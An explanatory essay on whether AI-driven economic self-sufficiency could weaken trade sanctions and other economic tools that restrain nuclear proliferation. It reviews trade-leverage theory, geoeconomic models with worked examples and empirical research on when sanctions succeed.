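# Does AI-enabled economic self-sufficiency weaken the tools that restrain weapons proliferation?

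## What is claimed about AI, trade and weapons restraint?

Proliferation is the spread of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons to states or groups that lack them. Governments try to prevent it partly through economic pressure. A state that starts a nuclear weapons program risks losing markets, loans, fuel, technology and sometimes the protection of a stronger ally. The claim is that artificial intelligence will weaken this pressure. If AI and robots let a country make at home what it now buys abroad, other countries have less to withhold from it, and a government that wants nuclear weapons has less reason not to build them.

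Writers on AI have set out parts of this argument, mostly in passing. The most direct version is in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), a collection of scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. In the scenario about states, cheap machines with human-like dexterity automate mining, manufacturing, farming and the defense industries. Cheap solar power reduces the need for imported energy, and countries trade less and less. Some value sovereignty enough to cut trade further than is efficient. Each country comes to treat its relations with the others as expendable and expects them to do the same. Diplomacy through trade stops working, countries increase their preparations for war, and the tension reinforces itself until automated drone fleets escalate border incidents into a general war.

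Critch and Tsimerman present this scenario as possible and avoidable, not as a forecast. They do not estimate how fast trade would shrink, and they give no evidence that trade diplomacy restrains anyone today. They also do not mention sanctions or nuclear proliferation in this scenario. The claim that weaker trade diplomacy would lead more states to acquire nuclear weapons is therefore an extension of their story, though a natural one. In another of their scenarios, a robotics company at odds with governments secretly develops a biological weapon. The program escapes detection because the company's robots build and run the laboratory equipment. The company benefits from needing no suppliers, which is a different advantage from not fearing a trade cut-off.

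A second argument concerns the countries that do the restraining. The forum post *AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026), labeled "fairly speculative" by its author, argues that workers have political weight at home because the economy needs their labor, and that countries similarly have weight abroad because others gain by trading with them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, could remove both kinds of need. If one nation became overwhelmingly productive, other nations' comparative advantages would erode, and with them that nation's incentive to keep up shared rules. The post borrows a distinction between "maritime" powers, which live by trade, and "continental" ones, which aim at complete self-sufficiency. According to the essay *By Land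 or by Sea* (2025), maritime powers care about rules because they want the oceans open to everyone's shipping, and since 1945 they have built institutions that lower the cost of trade and that dozens of members enforce together.

A country keeps its comparative advantage even when another becomes better at producing everything, because comparative advantage depends on how much of one good each country must give up to make another. Suppose a rich country gives up one machine for every tonne of grain it grows, and a poorer country gives up only half a machine. If they trade at three quarters of a machine per tonne, each gains a quarter of a machine on every tonne, or 250 machines a year on a thousand tonnes. If AI then multiplies the rich country's output of both goods by a hundred, the same trade still brings it 250 machines, but that gain is a hundred times smaller as a share of its income,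 while the poorer country's gain is as large a share as before.

So AGI could end the leading country's dependence on its partners while leaving them as dependent as before. That supports the post's concern about international rules, but it is poor support for a claim about proliferation, since the countries leading in AI, the United States and China, already have nuclear weapons. A leader that loses little by cutting off trade would also lose less by imposing sanctions. It might not still want to organize them or keep other countries involved, though, and the post's prediction that bilateral deals will replace broad alliances is a good reason for doubt.

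### Would tensions rise?

A government deciding whether to build nuclear weapons weighs the benefits against the drawbacks. The drawbacks shrink if other states lose trade leverage over it, meaning the power to change its conduct by threatening to withhold something it needs. Rising tension makes the weapons more valuable to it. Critch and Tsimerman's story contains both effects, but either can occur without the other. In a calm world, few governments might want the bomb even if trade threats had lost all force.

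*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to expect either more tension or less. Fast growth from AI might promote peace, and scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. AGI could also help to monitor arms control agreements. But it might also make the balance of power hard to judge and leave states afraid that a rival was about to overtake them. Some analysts fear that AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would undo its nuclear deterrent. The paper cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. None of these effects depends on trade, so if AI makes states more afraid of each other, demand for nuclear weapons could rise even if economic threats remained as effective as before.

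### The tools that restrain proliferation

Trade threats work alongside many other instruments. The main legal one is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty counts only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. These states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help other states make them. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that no nuclear material moves from peaceful uses to weapons.

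Trade is part of the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Parties may supply nuclear material, and equipment specially designed to handle it, to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. In return, every party has a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A state that no longer needed foreign reactors or fuel would give up less by leaving. The treaty sets no penalty for breaking it, so any penalty has to come from the UN Security Council or individual governments.

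Nearly every state belongs to the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (Lederer, 2026) gives the number of parties as 191. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025, and 144 of them also had an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to sites and information. Inspections don't stop proliferation by themselves, but they make it more likely that other governments will find out in time to act.

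Some of the measures those governments can then take are economic. Economic sanctions are limits on trade, finance or aid that governments impose to change or punish a state's policy. Iran is the current case. In its *U.S. Statement* to the IAEA's board, the U.S. government (2025) described the earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran as back in effect. Export controls are licensing rules and bans that keep particular goods, software or knowledge from particular buyers. They are less effective if a buyer refused by one country can buy from another, so exporting countries form supplier groups with common rules. The best known is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which grew out of the reaction to India's nuclear test in 1974. Hiroshima Prefecture's (2026) report on states' nuclear records covers whether countries have such controls and whether they make the additional protocol a condition of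 supply.

Governments also offer rewards, such as aid, loans, reactor fuel and access to markets. Like sanctions, these rewards depend on the target wanting what others have.

Alliances restrain proliferation differently. A state that trusts a protector's promise to defend it, including with nuclear weapons ("extended deterrence"), has less need for its own, and the protector can threaten to withdraw its protection. Not everyone regards these arrangements as a restraint. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, several states at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference criticized the stationing of American nuclear weapons in allied countries, and negotiators removed language on the subject from the fourth revision of the draft outcome document.

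Military force, the last resort, doesn't depend on trade with the target, but it can leave inspectors unable to keep track of nuclear material. Iran's nuclear facilities were attacked in June 2025. That November, the IAEA's director general told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but did not yet have full access to the others, and that the status of Iran's enriched uranium needed urgent attention.

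### Punishment, denial and protection

Economic tools restrain weapons programs in two ways. Punishment makes a country poorer for having a program. A ban on its oil exports, for example, reduces its income but doesn't directly affect its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Denial keeps the program from getting what it needs, as when a licensing office refuses to let a firm export the special steel used in centrifuges. Some measures both punish and deny, such as a ban on advanced machine tools.

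Self-sufficiency affects punishment and denial differently. To escape punishment, a state must be able to do without foreigners across much of its economy, in food, energy, medicine, machinery and finance. To escape denial, it needs only the items on a fairly short list. A country that imports most of its food and fuel could still learn to make its own centrifuge parts, perhaps with the help of AI, while one that produces all its own food and energy could still be stopped by the lack of the right alloy. The self-sufficient states that Critch and Tsimerman imagine have escaped punishment, whereas the robotics company they imagine has escaped denial. Anyone who treats the two as the same will tend to overstate either how much automation a proliferator needs or how much freedom a given amount of automation would provide.

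Punishment and denial also differ in timing. Punishment works mainly as a threat, before a government commits to a weapons program. Once the government has decided to accept sanctions, they can change its mind only if they hurt more than it expected. Denial can slow down even a government that no longer cares about the harm, though it usually delays the program without changing the government's mind.

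Trade dependence is how much a state would still lose after finding substitutes if trade with a given partner or group stopped. Security dependence is reliance on another state's troops, arms or promise of defense. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, traces the idea that lopsided trade dependence converts into political power to the economist Albert Hirschman in 1945.

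The same patron often supplies both export markets and military protection, so when a country drops a weapons program under that patron's pressure, it can be hard to tell which it feared losing. The distinction matters because automated factories might one day remove the fear of losing export markets, while automated farms and mines would change little for a country that fears facing a hostile neighbor alone. AI could also reduce security dependence, since Critch and Tsimerman's scenario includes automated defense industries and drones that replace soldiers. But it is doubtful that a drone fleet can replace a nuclear guarantee, and a state that had lost such a guarantee might well want a bomb more.

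### Four links

The claim that AI weakens the restraint on proliferation holds only if all of the following are true.

1. Past restraint depended to a significant extent on trade.
2. AI reduces states' dependence on trade.
3. It does so in the states that might seek nuclear weapons.
4. No other restraint makes up for the loss.

Any loss of restraint would depend on how much of past restraint came from the fear of losing trade, multiplied by how much AI reduces trade dependence. With invented numbers, if that fear accounted for a tenth of past restraint and AI halved trade dependence in the states concerned, restraint would fall by a twentieth before anything else adjusted. If the fear accounted for half of past restraint, the same change would reduce restraint by a quarter.

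The link between trade and past restraint rests on historical evidence about states that started nuclear programs, states that gave them up, and states that continued under sanctions. This evidence is hard to interpret because of a selection effect. The states that others sanction are the ones that earlier threats failed to deter, while a threat that worked may have left no trace. The other three links rest partly on forecasts about machines that do not yet exist in the necessary numbers and about how governments would respond to them.

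Writers who study the AI industry are more cautious about whether AI reduces dependence than those who imagine fully automated states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends making AI chips domestically to reduce a country's dependence on outsiders and improve its bargaining power. The broader claim about AI and self-sufficiency applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns against equating resilience with complete national self-sufficiency. Even the United States, home to many of the leading chip designers and cloud companies, relies heavily on Asian factories for fabrication, memory and packaging. A country that controls one chokepoint, a good or service with few suppliers and no quick substitute, is still exposed at the others.

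The claim is harder to support for states that depend on others for AI. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about ninety percent of the computing power behind frontier AI (the most capable current models) and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. Almost every other state reaches frontier AI through foreign companies' cloud services. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers that securing access to frontier AI is the biggest step they can take to keep their economic and military leverage. A government that wanted nuclear weapons might therefore replace its dependence on imported goods with dependence on imported AI, unless models it could download and run on its own machines proved good enough.

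Diplomatic restraints on proliferation are in poor shape. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the treaty's review conference ended in May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran must never have nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be too strong, since the delegations reaffirmed their general support for the treaty, and neither the treaty nor inspections depend on an agreed conference document. But if economic threats did lose their force, governments would have to rely more on alliances, inspections and air strikes, all of which they are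 already quarreling over.

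## How does dependence on trade become leverage?

Both sides gain from trade, so either can hurt the other by stopping it. A government has leverage when its partner would lose more from the break or need longer to recover. Albert Hirschman set out this idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), written after Germany had used trade to pressure its smaller neighbors. Imports strengthen a country directly by supplying things it would need in a war, which Hirschman called the supply effect. His "influence effect," which matters more for sanctions, is the power a country gains from being able to interrupt trade that its partners cannot easily do without.

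In Hirschman's account, this power grows with how much the partner gains from the trade and with how long and painful the adjustment to losing it would be. Exporters in the partner country, and the regions that depend on them, add to this power by pressing their government to stay on good terms. Differences in size create much of the imbalance. The same trade may make up half of a small country's exports but only 2 percent of its large neighbor's imports, so only the small country would have to reorganize its economy if the trade stopped.

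Hirschman thought small countries should avoid doing too much of their trade with any one great power, and he devised an index to measure the danger. In its modern form, the index adds up the squares of each partner's share of a country's trade. A country with four equal partners scores 0.25, and one that does 70 percent of its trade with one partner and 10 percent with each of three others scores 0.52. The index doesn't measure how much a country makes at home or how easily it could replace what it buys. A country could import all its bananas from one neighbor and lose little if the bananas stopped coming. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) builds on Hirschman's work with a measure of power that includes both home production and ease of replacement.

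In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye treated a country's ability to replace what it loses as central. They used "sensitivity" for how fast and how badly a change abroad hurts a country while its policies stay the same, and "vulnerability" for the harm that remains after the government has adapted. Suppose two countries each import a third of their oil, and an embargo causes queues at filling stations in both. They are equally sensitive, but if one can reopen its own oilfields within two years and the other has none, the second is much more vulnerable.

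Trade dependence already accounts for substitutes, so it is what Keohane and Nye call vulnerability, the harm that remains after a country adjusts. Sensitivity, the harm before it adjusts, still matters to a government that could fall within months. But nuclear weapons programs usually take years, and a government that expects the harm to fade can decide to wait.

### Chokepoints in finance and data

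*Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) shifted attention from pairs of countries to networks. Payment systems and the internet tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining where most others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can watch its traffic (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States has done both with SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. On the internet, the United States has relied much more on surveillance than on exclusion.

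The dollar is a financial chokepoint because so many international payments pass through banks subject to American law. The United States can therefore influence trade that involves no Americans. It can tell a European bank to stop financing trade between Iran and a third country or lose its American business, even if that trade is legal where the bank is based. This threat is known as a secondary sanction. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, stress that the bank complies voluntarily, because its American business is worth more than the trade it gives up. A bank will refuse a demand that costs it more than its American business is worth.

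Some chokepoints, such as rare earths, oil and gas, come from geology, while others come from scale. A payment system with few members is a poor substitute for one that everybody uses, even if its software is just as good, so a state can't escape the dollar system just by writing its own payment software.

### What gives a state coercive power

Economists largely neglected Hirschman's question after the Second World War and have only recently returned to it. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) models a threat as a choice between two outcomes. If the target complies, it keeps its trade but makes the concession the stronger state wants (its inside option). If it refuses, it does as it likes but loses the trade (its outside option). The target gives in only if complying leaves it at least as well off as refusing. The stronger state's power is therefore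 the most the target would give up to keep its trade, which is the gap in value between the two options before the stronger state demands anything. According to *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026), the central observations of this approach are that economic coercion, like war, is a bargaining problem and that states can manipulate both options.

A state can widen the gap by combining threats. A government that would tolerate losing one import may give way if it also stands to lose bank payments, loans and foreign technology. Financial pressure alone can be enough at the right moment. During the Suez crisis, the United States threatened to withhold support for the pound while speculators were selling it, and Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal.

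A coalition's power also rises steeply as it approaches full control of an input. In Clayton and colleagues' model of coercion and fragmentation, losing suppliers who provide a share ω of a country's foreign purchases multiplies the price of the imported bundle by (1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)), where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. For financial services, where they set σ at 1.78, a coalition that controls 85 percent of the foreign supply can make the bundle about 11 times as expensive, and one that controls 95 percent about 47 times. For other goods and services, where they set σ at 6, the price rises by only 46 and 82 percent. Home suppliers reduce the effect in both cases.

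According to estimates from 2019 trade data, the United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90 percent of the financial services that a country buys abroad. China's power comes almost entirely from manufacturing. The estimates use broad categories, so they can miss a Chinese chokepoint in a particular mineral, and they don't count Chinese parts inside goods that other countries export. Still, they help explain why the American-led coalition so often turns to financial sanctions.

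### Why targets reduce their dependence

A government that expects to be threatened with a trade cut-off has reason to build alternative sources of supply beforehand. In the same model, each government first decides how far to subsidize home suppliers and restrict foreign ones. The dominant power then makes its demands, backed by the threat of a cut-off. It demands as much as the target will accept, which leaves the target no better off than if it had refused. The target can do better only by improving how well it would fare without the dominant power's goods.

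In the simplest version of the model, which covers only financial services, every country bans the dominant power's services and relies on its own. All of them end up poorer than they would be without coercion. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark, and their general model allows less extreme outcomes. A dominant power can gain by committing to limit its coercion, because countries that trust the limit stay in its network and remain dependent on it. Because the dominant power's leverage rises steeply as it nears full control of supply, a target can become much safer by finding a small alternative supplier, without giving up most of its trade.

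The model also assumes that countries can rearrange their purchases after a cut-off but can't build a new financial system in time. If that is right, a government planning a nuclear weapons program should build its substitutes before anyone discovers the program.

A government that offers aid and threatens only to withdraw it gives the target's firms little reason to start making everything at home, because the target keeps its ordinary trade if it refuses. The nuclear deal between the United States and India, for example, offered India access to civilian nuclear technology in return for its integration into nonproliferation efforts. A threat to cut off India's existing trade would have given Indian firms more reason to find substitutes.

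### How much would a state lose?

Costas Arkolakis, Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare showed in 2012 that a wide class of trade models gives the same simple answer. The share of real income a country would lose by moving to autarky, complete self-sufficiency, is

1 − λ^(1/ε)

where λ is the share of its spending that goes to home-made goods while it is still trading. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between foreign and home-made goods. If ε is 5, a 1 percent rise in the cost of imports reduces spending on them, relative to home-made goods, by about 5 percent.

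If imports would be easy to replace and people spend most of their money on domestic products, imports can't be saving them much. Cutting off all imports raises the cost of living by a factor of λ^(−1/ε), so the same income buys λ^(1/ε) times as much as before. The loss equation in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* reduces to the same formula if the embargo covers every import, returns to scale are constant and ε equals σ − 1.

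A hypothetical country, the open state, spends 60 percent of its income on domestic goods and has a trade elasticity (ε) of 5. Autarky would raise its cost of living by 10.8 percent and cut its real income by 9.7 percent. A more sheltered state with the same elasticity, which spends 80 percent of its income on domestic goods, would lose 4.4 percent of its real income. The open state could reduce its own loss to 5.0 percent without importing less if its buyers could switch more easily between imports and domestic goods, so that ε rose to 10.

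A country that buys only a tenth of its goods abroad can be just as exposed as one that buys far more, if that tenth is hard to replace. When λ is 0.9, the loss is 10 percent if ε is 1 and 2.1 percent if ε is 5. An ε of 1 is plausible, since the σ for financial services implies an ε of about 0.8. Robots might let the open state raise its home share from 60 to 90 percent, but it would be no less vulnerable if the remaining tenth were things it could not make or replace.

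The formula compares an economy that trades with one that has already adjusted to autarky, so it measures vulnerability but leaves out the unemployment, idle factories and bank runs during the adjustment. It also assumes that the elasticity stays the same until imports reach zero, although losing the last shipment of a medicine surely matters more than losing the first. Economists find trade elasticities hard to estimate even for ordinary price changes. The formula also holds the country's own productivity fixed. Because it treats the population as a single consumer, it can't show whether the loss falls on the army or on the poor.

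A country with a high λ is not necessarily prosperous. Years of sanctions can raise λ by forcing people to buy low-quality domestic goods. A further embargo would do little additional harm to such a country because earlier sanctions have already done so much damage.

### A simple deterrence rule

The simplest rule for weighing such a loss against the benefits is that a state starts a weapons program if

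B > p × C

where B is the program's benefit, p is the probability that other states impose sanctions, and C is what the sanctions would cost. All the amounts are shares of national income. A benefit of 6 percent means that the government would give up 6 percent of national income each year, for as long as sanctions lasted, to have the program.

The rule simplifies a condition from Clayton and colleagues, in which the target compares complying with refusing and facing a punishment that may not take effect. The results below assume a benefit of 6 percent and a probability of 0.8.

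| Invented state | λ | ε | Loss from autarky | Expected cost | Starts a program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.6 | 5 | 9.7% | 7.8% | No |
| Sheltered | 0.8 | 5 | 4.4% | 3.5% | Yes |
| Open, with easier substitution | 0.6 | 10 | 5.0% | 4.0% | Yes |
| Few imports, hard to replace | 0.9 | 1 | 10.0% | 8.0% | No |

Sanctions stop deterring the open state once its home share passes about 68 percent. At that point it would still import almost a third of what it buys, so deterrence can fail long before a country is self-sufficient. Making sanctions more certain would not deter the sheltered state, because even a guaranteed loss of 4.4 percent is less than the benefit of 6 percent. These results depend heavily on B. If a frightened government valued the weapons at 12 percent of income, sanctions would deter none of the four states.

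If the sender knew B exactly, it would seldom have to impose sanctions, because it would know which demands the target would accept. But it has to guess, and when it guesses too low, the target refuses and the sender imposes sanctions. Governments also impose sanctions for reasons other than deterrence. The sanctions on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine may have been a failed threat, an attempt to weaken its war economy, or both. This uncertainty about their purpose makes it hard to judge how often sanctions succeed.

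### What the example leaves out

Few embargoes cut off all trade. If a coalition supplies only half of the open state's imports, and the other suppliers keep selling, the formula applies to the 20 percent of spending that the coalition can cut off. The loss is 4.4 percent, less than half the cost of autarky. The expected cost falls to 3.5 percent, so the open state starts its program.

Outsiders can also weaken a boycott by buying the target's exports. Suppose they buy enough that the open state's export prices fall by only a fifth. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, with constant returns to scale, the boycott would then reduce the state's income by 6.1 percent, and the expected loss of 4.9 percent is too small to deter it. China and India softened the sanctions on Russian oil and gas in this way, and Russia obtained many Western goods through Turkey and Central Asia.

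The sender's own losses affect p, which the example fixes at 0.8. Suppose the open state gets all its imports from a partner whose economy is 40 times as large. If trade is balanced, the partner spends 1 percent of its income on the open state's goods, and with the same elasticity it would lose 0.2 percent of its income by giving them up. In money that is almost as much as the open state loses, but the larger country would barely notice, so its threat is believable unless the goods include something it can't replace or the exporters who would lose sales have influence over its government. A sender may also carry out a threat at a loss to show other states that its threats are serious.

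Finally, the rule assumes that a state without a weapons program escapes sanctions. A government may doubt this, especially if it thinks its rivals want to weaken or overthrow it. If q is the probability of facing the same sanctions anyway, the cost of starting a program is only (p − q) × C. With q at 0.3, the cost to the open state falls from 7.8 to 4.9 percent, and it starts the program. Similarly, if a state already under sanctions sees only an even chance that a promise to lift them will be kept, stopping its program is worth half of what the sanctions cost it. Harsher threats don't help if they convince the target that it will be punished whatever it does. If p rises to 1 but q rises to 0.5, the cost of starting a program is still 4.9 percent.

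## When do economic sanctions work?

If governments weigh what sanctions would cost them, sanctions should succeed more often against countries that have more trade to lose. Researchers have tested this on long lists of past cases. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues compiled the best-known list, of 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. They split cases with several targets, goals or phases into separate observations, and counted 70 of the resulting 204 as successes. The common claim that sanctions work about a third of the time comes from this count.

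Hufbauer and colleagues score each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the country imposing the sanctions (the "sender") got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the scores and call 9 or more a success, so both scores must be at least 3. A sender that got everything it wanted with little or no help from its sanctions scores 8 (4 × 2), which counts as a failure. One that got part of what it wanted with substantial help from sanctions scores 9 (3 × 3), a success. The scores draw on what earlier scholars concluded about each case and involve a good deal of judgment. Because they measure only changes in the target's conduct, sanctions that only satisfied angry voters or deterred a third country from misbehaving count as failures.

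*Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a later dataset, TIES, which includes threats that the sender never carried out. Its success rate depends on whether researchers count negotiated settlements, which end many of the disputes, as successes. In *Post-Cold War sanctioning by the EU, the UN, and the US*, Weber and Schneider (2022) merged and updated TIES, the Hufbauer data and other sources to create EUSANCT, which covers 326 threatened and imposed sanctions from 1989 to 2015. They found that sanctions had not become more successful overall during that period, and that the European Union and the United Nations appeared to succeed more often than the United States.

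The largest collection of sanctions cases is the Global Sanctions Data Base. Its latest version, described in *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 and excludes sanctions that were only threatened. *The global sanctions data base* (2020), which introduced the database, reported a success rate that rose until 1995 and then fell. *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), a literature survey by the Washington think tank CNAS, put the rate at about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20 percent for most narrowly targeted ones, such as bans on luxury goods.

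### Pape's recount

The political scientist Robert Pape thought even a one-third success rate was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he rechecked the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the 1990 edition of the Hufbauer study. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded, the concession came after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and nothing else explained it better. Five cases met all three criteria, about 4 percent of the 115.

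Of the 35 successes that Pape rejected, he attributed 18 to force: six military defeats, seven military threats and five foreign-backed coups or assassinations. In eight cases he found no meaningful concession. Six were trade disputes, which he doesn't regard as sanctions, and he could not determine the cause of the other three. So only eight of the disagreements are about whether the target gave in to the sender. The other 27 depend mainly on what counts as a sanction and on which pressure gets the credit when a government faces several at once. For example, Hufbauer and colleagues credit American economic pressure for Britain's retreat from Suez in 1956, while Pape thinks Britain gave way because the Soviet Union had threatened it with nuclear attack.

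Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the Hufbauer study, replied that it assessed whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, but Pape had judged it as if it assessed whether they caused the outcome. Pape defended his count in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). The political scientist David Baldwin concluded that the two sides "are talking about different things." Baldwin's standard was looser than either side's, since he counted punishing a target for its defiance as at least a partial success. Pape objected that sanctions could never fail by this standard.

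Pape's test suits the claim he was attacking, that sanctions can replace military force. It is too strict for judging whether trade helps to restrain weapons programs, because trade threats are one restraint among several and should only be expected to contribute. He also rechecked the successes but not the failures, so his count of successes could only fall. And he excluded embargoes meant to keep military technology from a rival, because they don't try to change the rival's mind. His 4 percent success rate therefore applies only to punishment, not to denial. Even so, one of the five successes he accepted concerns proliferation: South Korea's decision in the 1970s not to buy a plant for extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

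### What the sender asks for

The sender's goal makes a large difference. The table uses figures from Hufbauer and colleagues. The trade share is the share of the target's foreign trade that was with the sender before the sanctions. The cost is the target's loss from the sanctions, as a percentage of its gross national product (GNP).

| Sender's goal | Successes | Success rate | Trade share, successes / failures | Cost, successes / failures |
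|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 22 of 43 | 51% | 23.1 / 18.4 | 2.6 / 1.1 |
| Change of regime | 25 of 80 | 31% | 42.5 / 37.8 | 3.4 / 2.3 |
| End to a minor military adventure | 4 of 19 | 21% | 21.5 / 29.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |
| Weaker military potential | 9 of 29 | 31% | 36.9 / 21.2 | 2.1 / 0.7 |
| Other major policy change | 10 of 33 | 30% | 33.8 / 24.3 | 5.5 / 0.7 |
| All | 70 of 204 | 34% | 33.2 / 29.1 | 3.3 / 1.6 |

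Sanctions with modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeed about half the time. Efforts to stop nuclear programs mostly fall under "weaker military potential," a category in which 9 of 29 attempts, or 31 percent, succeeded. That rate probably overstates how well sanctions work, because at least three of the nine successes come from the two world wars, where armies decided the outcome. Without those three, the rate is 6 in 26, or 23 percent. An update of the same data in Cato Unbound, an online journal, covers 1970 to 2014 and gives 7 successes in 23 attempts (30 percent) for military goals, compared with 16 in 35 (46 percent) for modest ones.

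The classification has changed over time. The 1990 edition gave nuclear nonproliferation as an example of a *modest* goal, alongside human rights. That may be fair for a country that is only considering buying a sensitive plant, but it clearly isn't for one that believes a bomb will keep its government in power, and sanctions would have to cost that country far more to change its mind.

Targets of sanctions aimed at regime change traded the most with the country imposing them. These sanctions still succeeded much less often than those with modest demands, because rulers do not give up power to save their country's exports.

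### Does more trade predict success?

In the Hufbauer data, targets that gave way had done 33 percent of their trade with the sender, compared with 29 percent for targets that held out. This gap is small, and it is seldom statistically significant when Hufbauer and colleagues control for other factors. The gap is much wider for sanctions with military goals, at 37 percent versus 21 percent, but there are only 29 such observations, including the world wars.

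The economic cost to the target is a better predictor of success. Across all goals, successful sanctions cost the target twice as much as failed ones. The averages leave out Iraq, which refused to withdraw from Kuwait in 1990 even though sanctions were costing it roughly half its prewar national product.

A country's trade share does not always reflect the cost of sanctions because, like Hirschman's index, it ignores how much the country makes at home and how easily it could find other trading partners. For example, Yalcin and colleagues found that sanctions on Russia reduced its trade with the sanctioning countries by a relatively small amount on average, with very uneven effects. They add that lower trade costs may offset the sanctions and even leave Russia better off.

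Hirschman's idea that lopsided trade gives power to the larger partner is also hard to test on these cases, because nearly all of them are lopsided. In the median case, the sender's economy is about 105 times the size of the target's. Whether the sender is 10 or 200 times as large as the target makes little difference to the outcome in these cases.

The type of sanction matters more. Financial sanctions used alone succeeded in 19 of 53 observations, and bans on exports or imports without financial measures succeeded in 10 of 40. Most of the financial cases were cuts in aid to poorer countries, so they are weak evidence of how a rich country would respond to losing access to the dollar. Even so, a state that learned to make the goods it used to import could still need foreign money.

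Researchers often reach different results from the same data because they control for different variables. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat and colleagues (2013) used the TIES data to check which results hold when the other variables in the model change. Severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution predicted success for both threats and imposed sanctions, which they analyzed separately. Other factors also appeared to matter, but their statistical significance depended on the model.

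The result on severe costs supports the basic logic of trade leverage, since dependence on trade is one of the things that make a cut-off expensive. It also helps explain why trade itself often looks unimportant. If trade works by raising the cost of sanctions, a model that already includes that cost will show little additional effect from trade.

### Pooling the studies

*A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) pooled 334 estimates from 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018. Of the estimates, 174 concern trade between sender and target, 83 concern their earlier political relations, and 77 concern the length of the sanctions. The average estimate for trade is slightly negative, at −0.203, which would mean that sanctions work less well between close trading partners. But the estimates vary too widely, from −10.67 to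 3.05, for the average to mean much.

The average may also be distorted by publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to favor statistically significant results. An imprecise study reaches significance only if it finds a large effect. If the less precise studies in a field also report larger effects, selective publication is a likely reason. The basic test fits the equation

effect = β₀ + β₁ × SE + error

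where SE is the standard error, a measure of how imprecise an estimate is. β₁ measures the bias, and β₀ is the effect that a perfectly precise study would find. Demena and van Bergeijk then add variables for differences between the studies, such as their data and methods. They find modest bias in the results on trade and duration and substantial bias in those on earlier relations.

After these corrections, the estimated effects for a study with the most common design are 0.111 for trade, 0.695 for better earlier relations and −0.012 for longer sanctions, all statistically significant. So trade appears to help. The effect of duration is tiny and may partly reflect reverse causation, since sanctions that succeed quickly usually end quickly.

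The pooled figure of 0.111 doesn't show how much trade helps, because the studies measure trade in different units. If the figure came from a logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, each extra unit of trade would multiply the odds of success by e^0.111, or about 1.12. If one unit is the full range from no trade with the sender to trade only with the sender, moving across that range would raise a 34 percent success rate to only 37 percent. If one unit is a single percentage point of the target's trade, ten more points would raise the same rate to 61 percent.

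The sign of the trade effect is also uncertain. Studies that use TIES report trade effects about 0.19 lower than those that use the Hufbauer data. Replacing the Hufbauer data with TIES in the common design lowers the predicted effect from 0.111 to about −0.08, which is probably indistinguishable from zero. *Does research on economic sanctions suffer from publication bias?* (Demena, Benalcazar Jativa and colleagues, 2021), an earlier analysis by an overlapping team, covered 36 studies from the same years and found no significant effect of trade, duration or earlier relations after correcting for bias. The evidence had barely changed by 2025; the main change was in how the researchers allowed for differences between the studies. A result that depends so much on this choice deserves only modest confidence.

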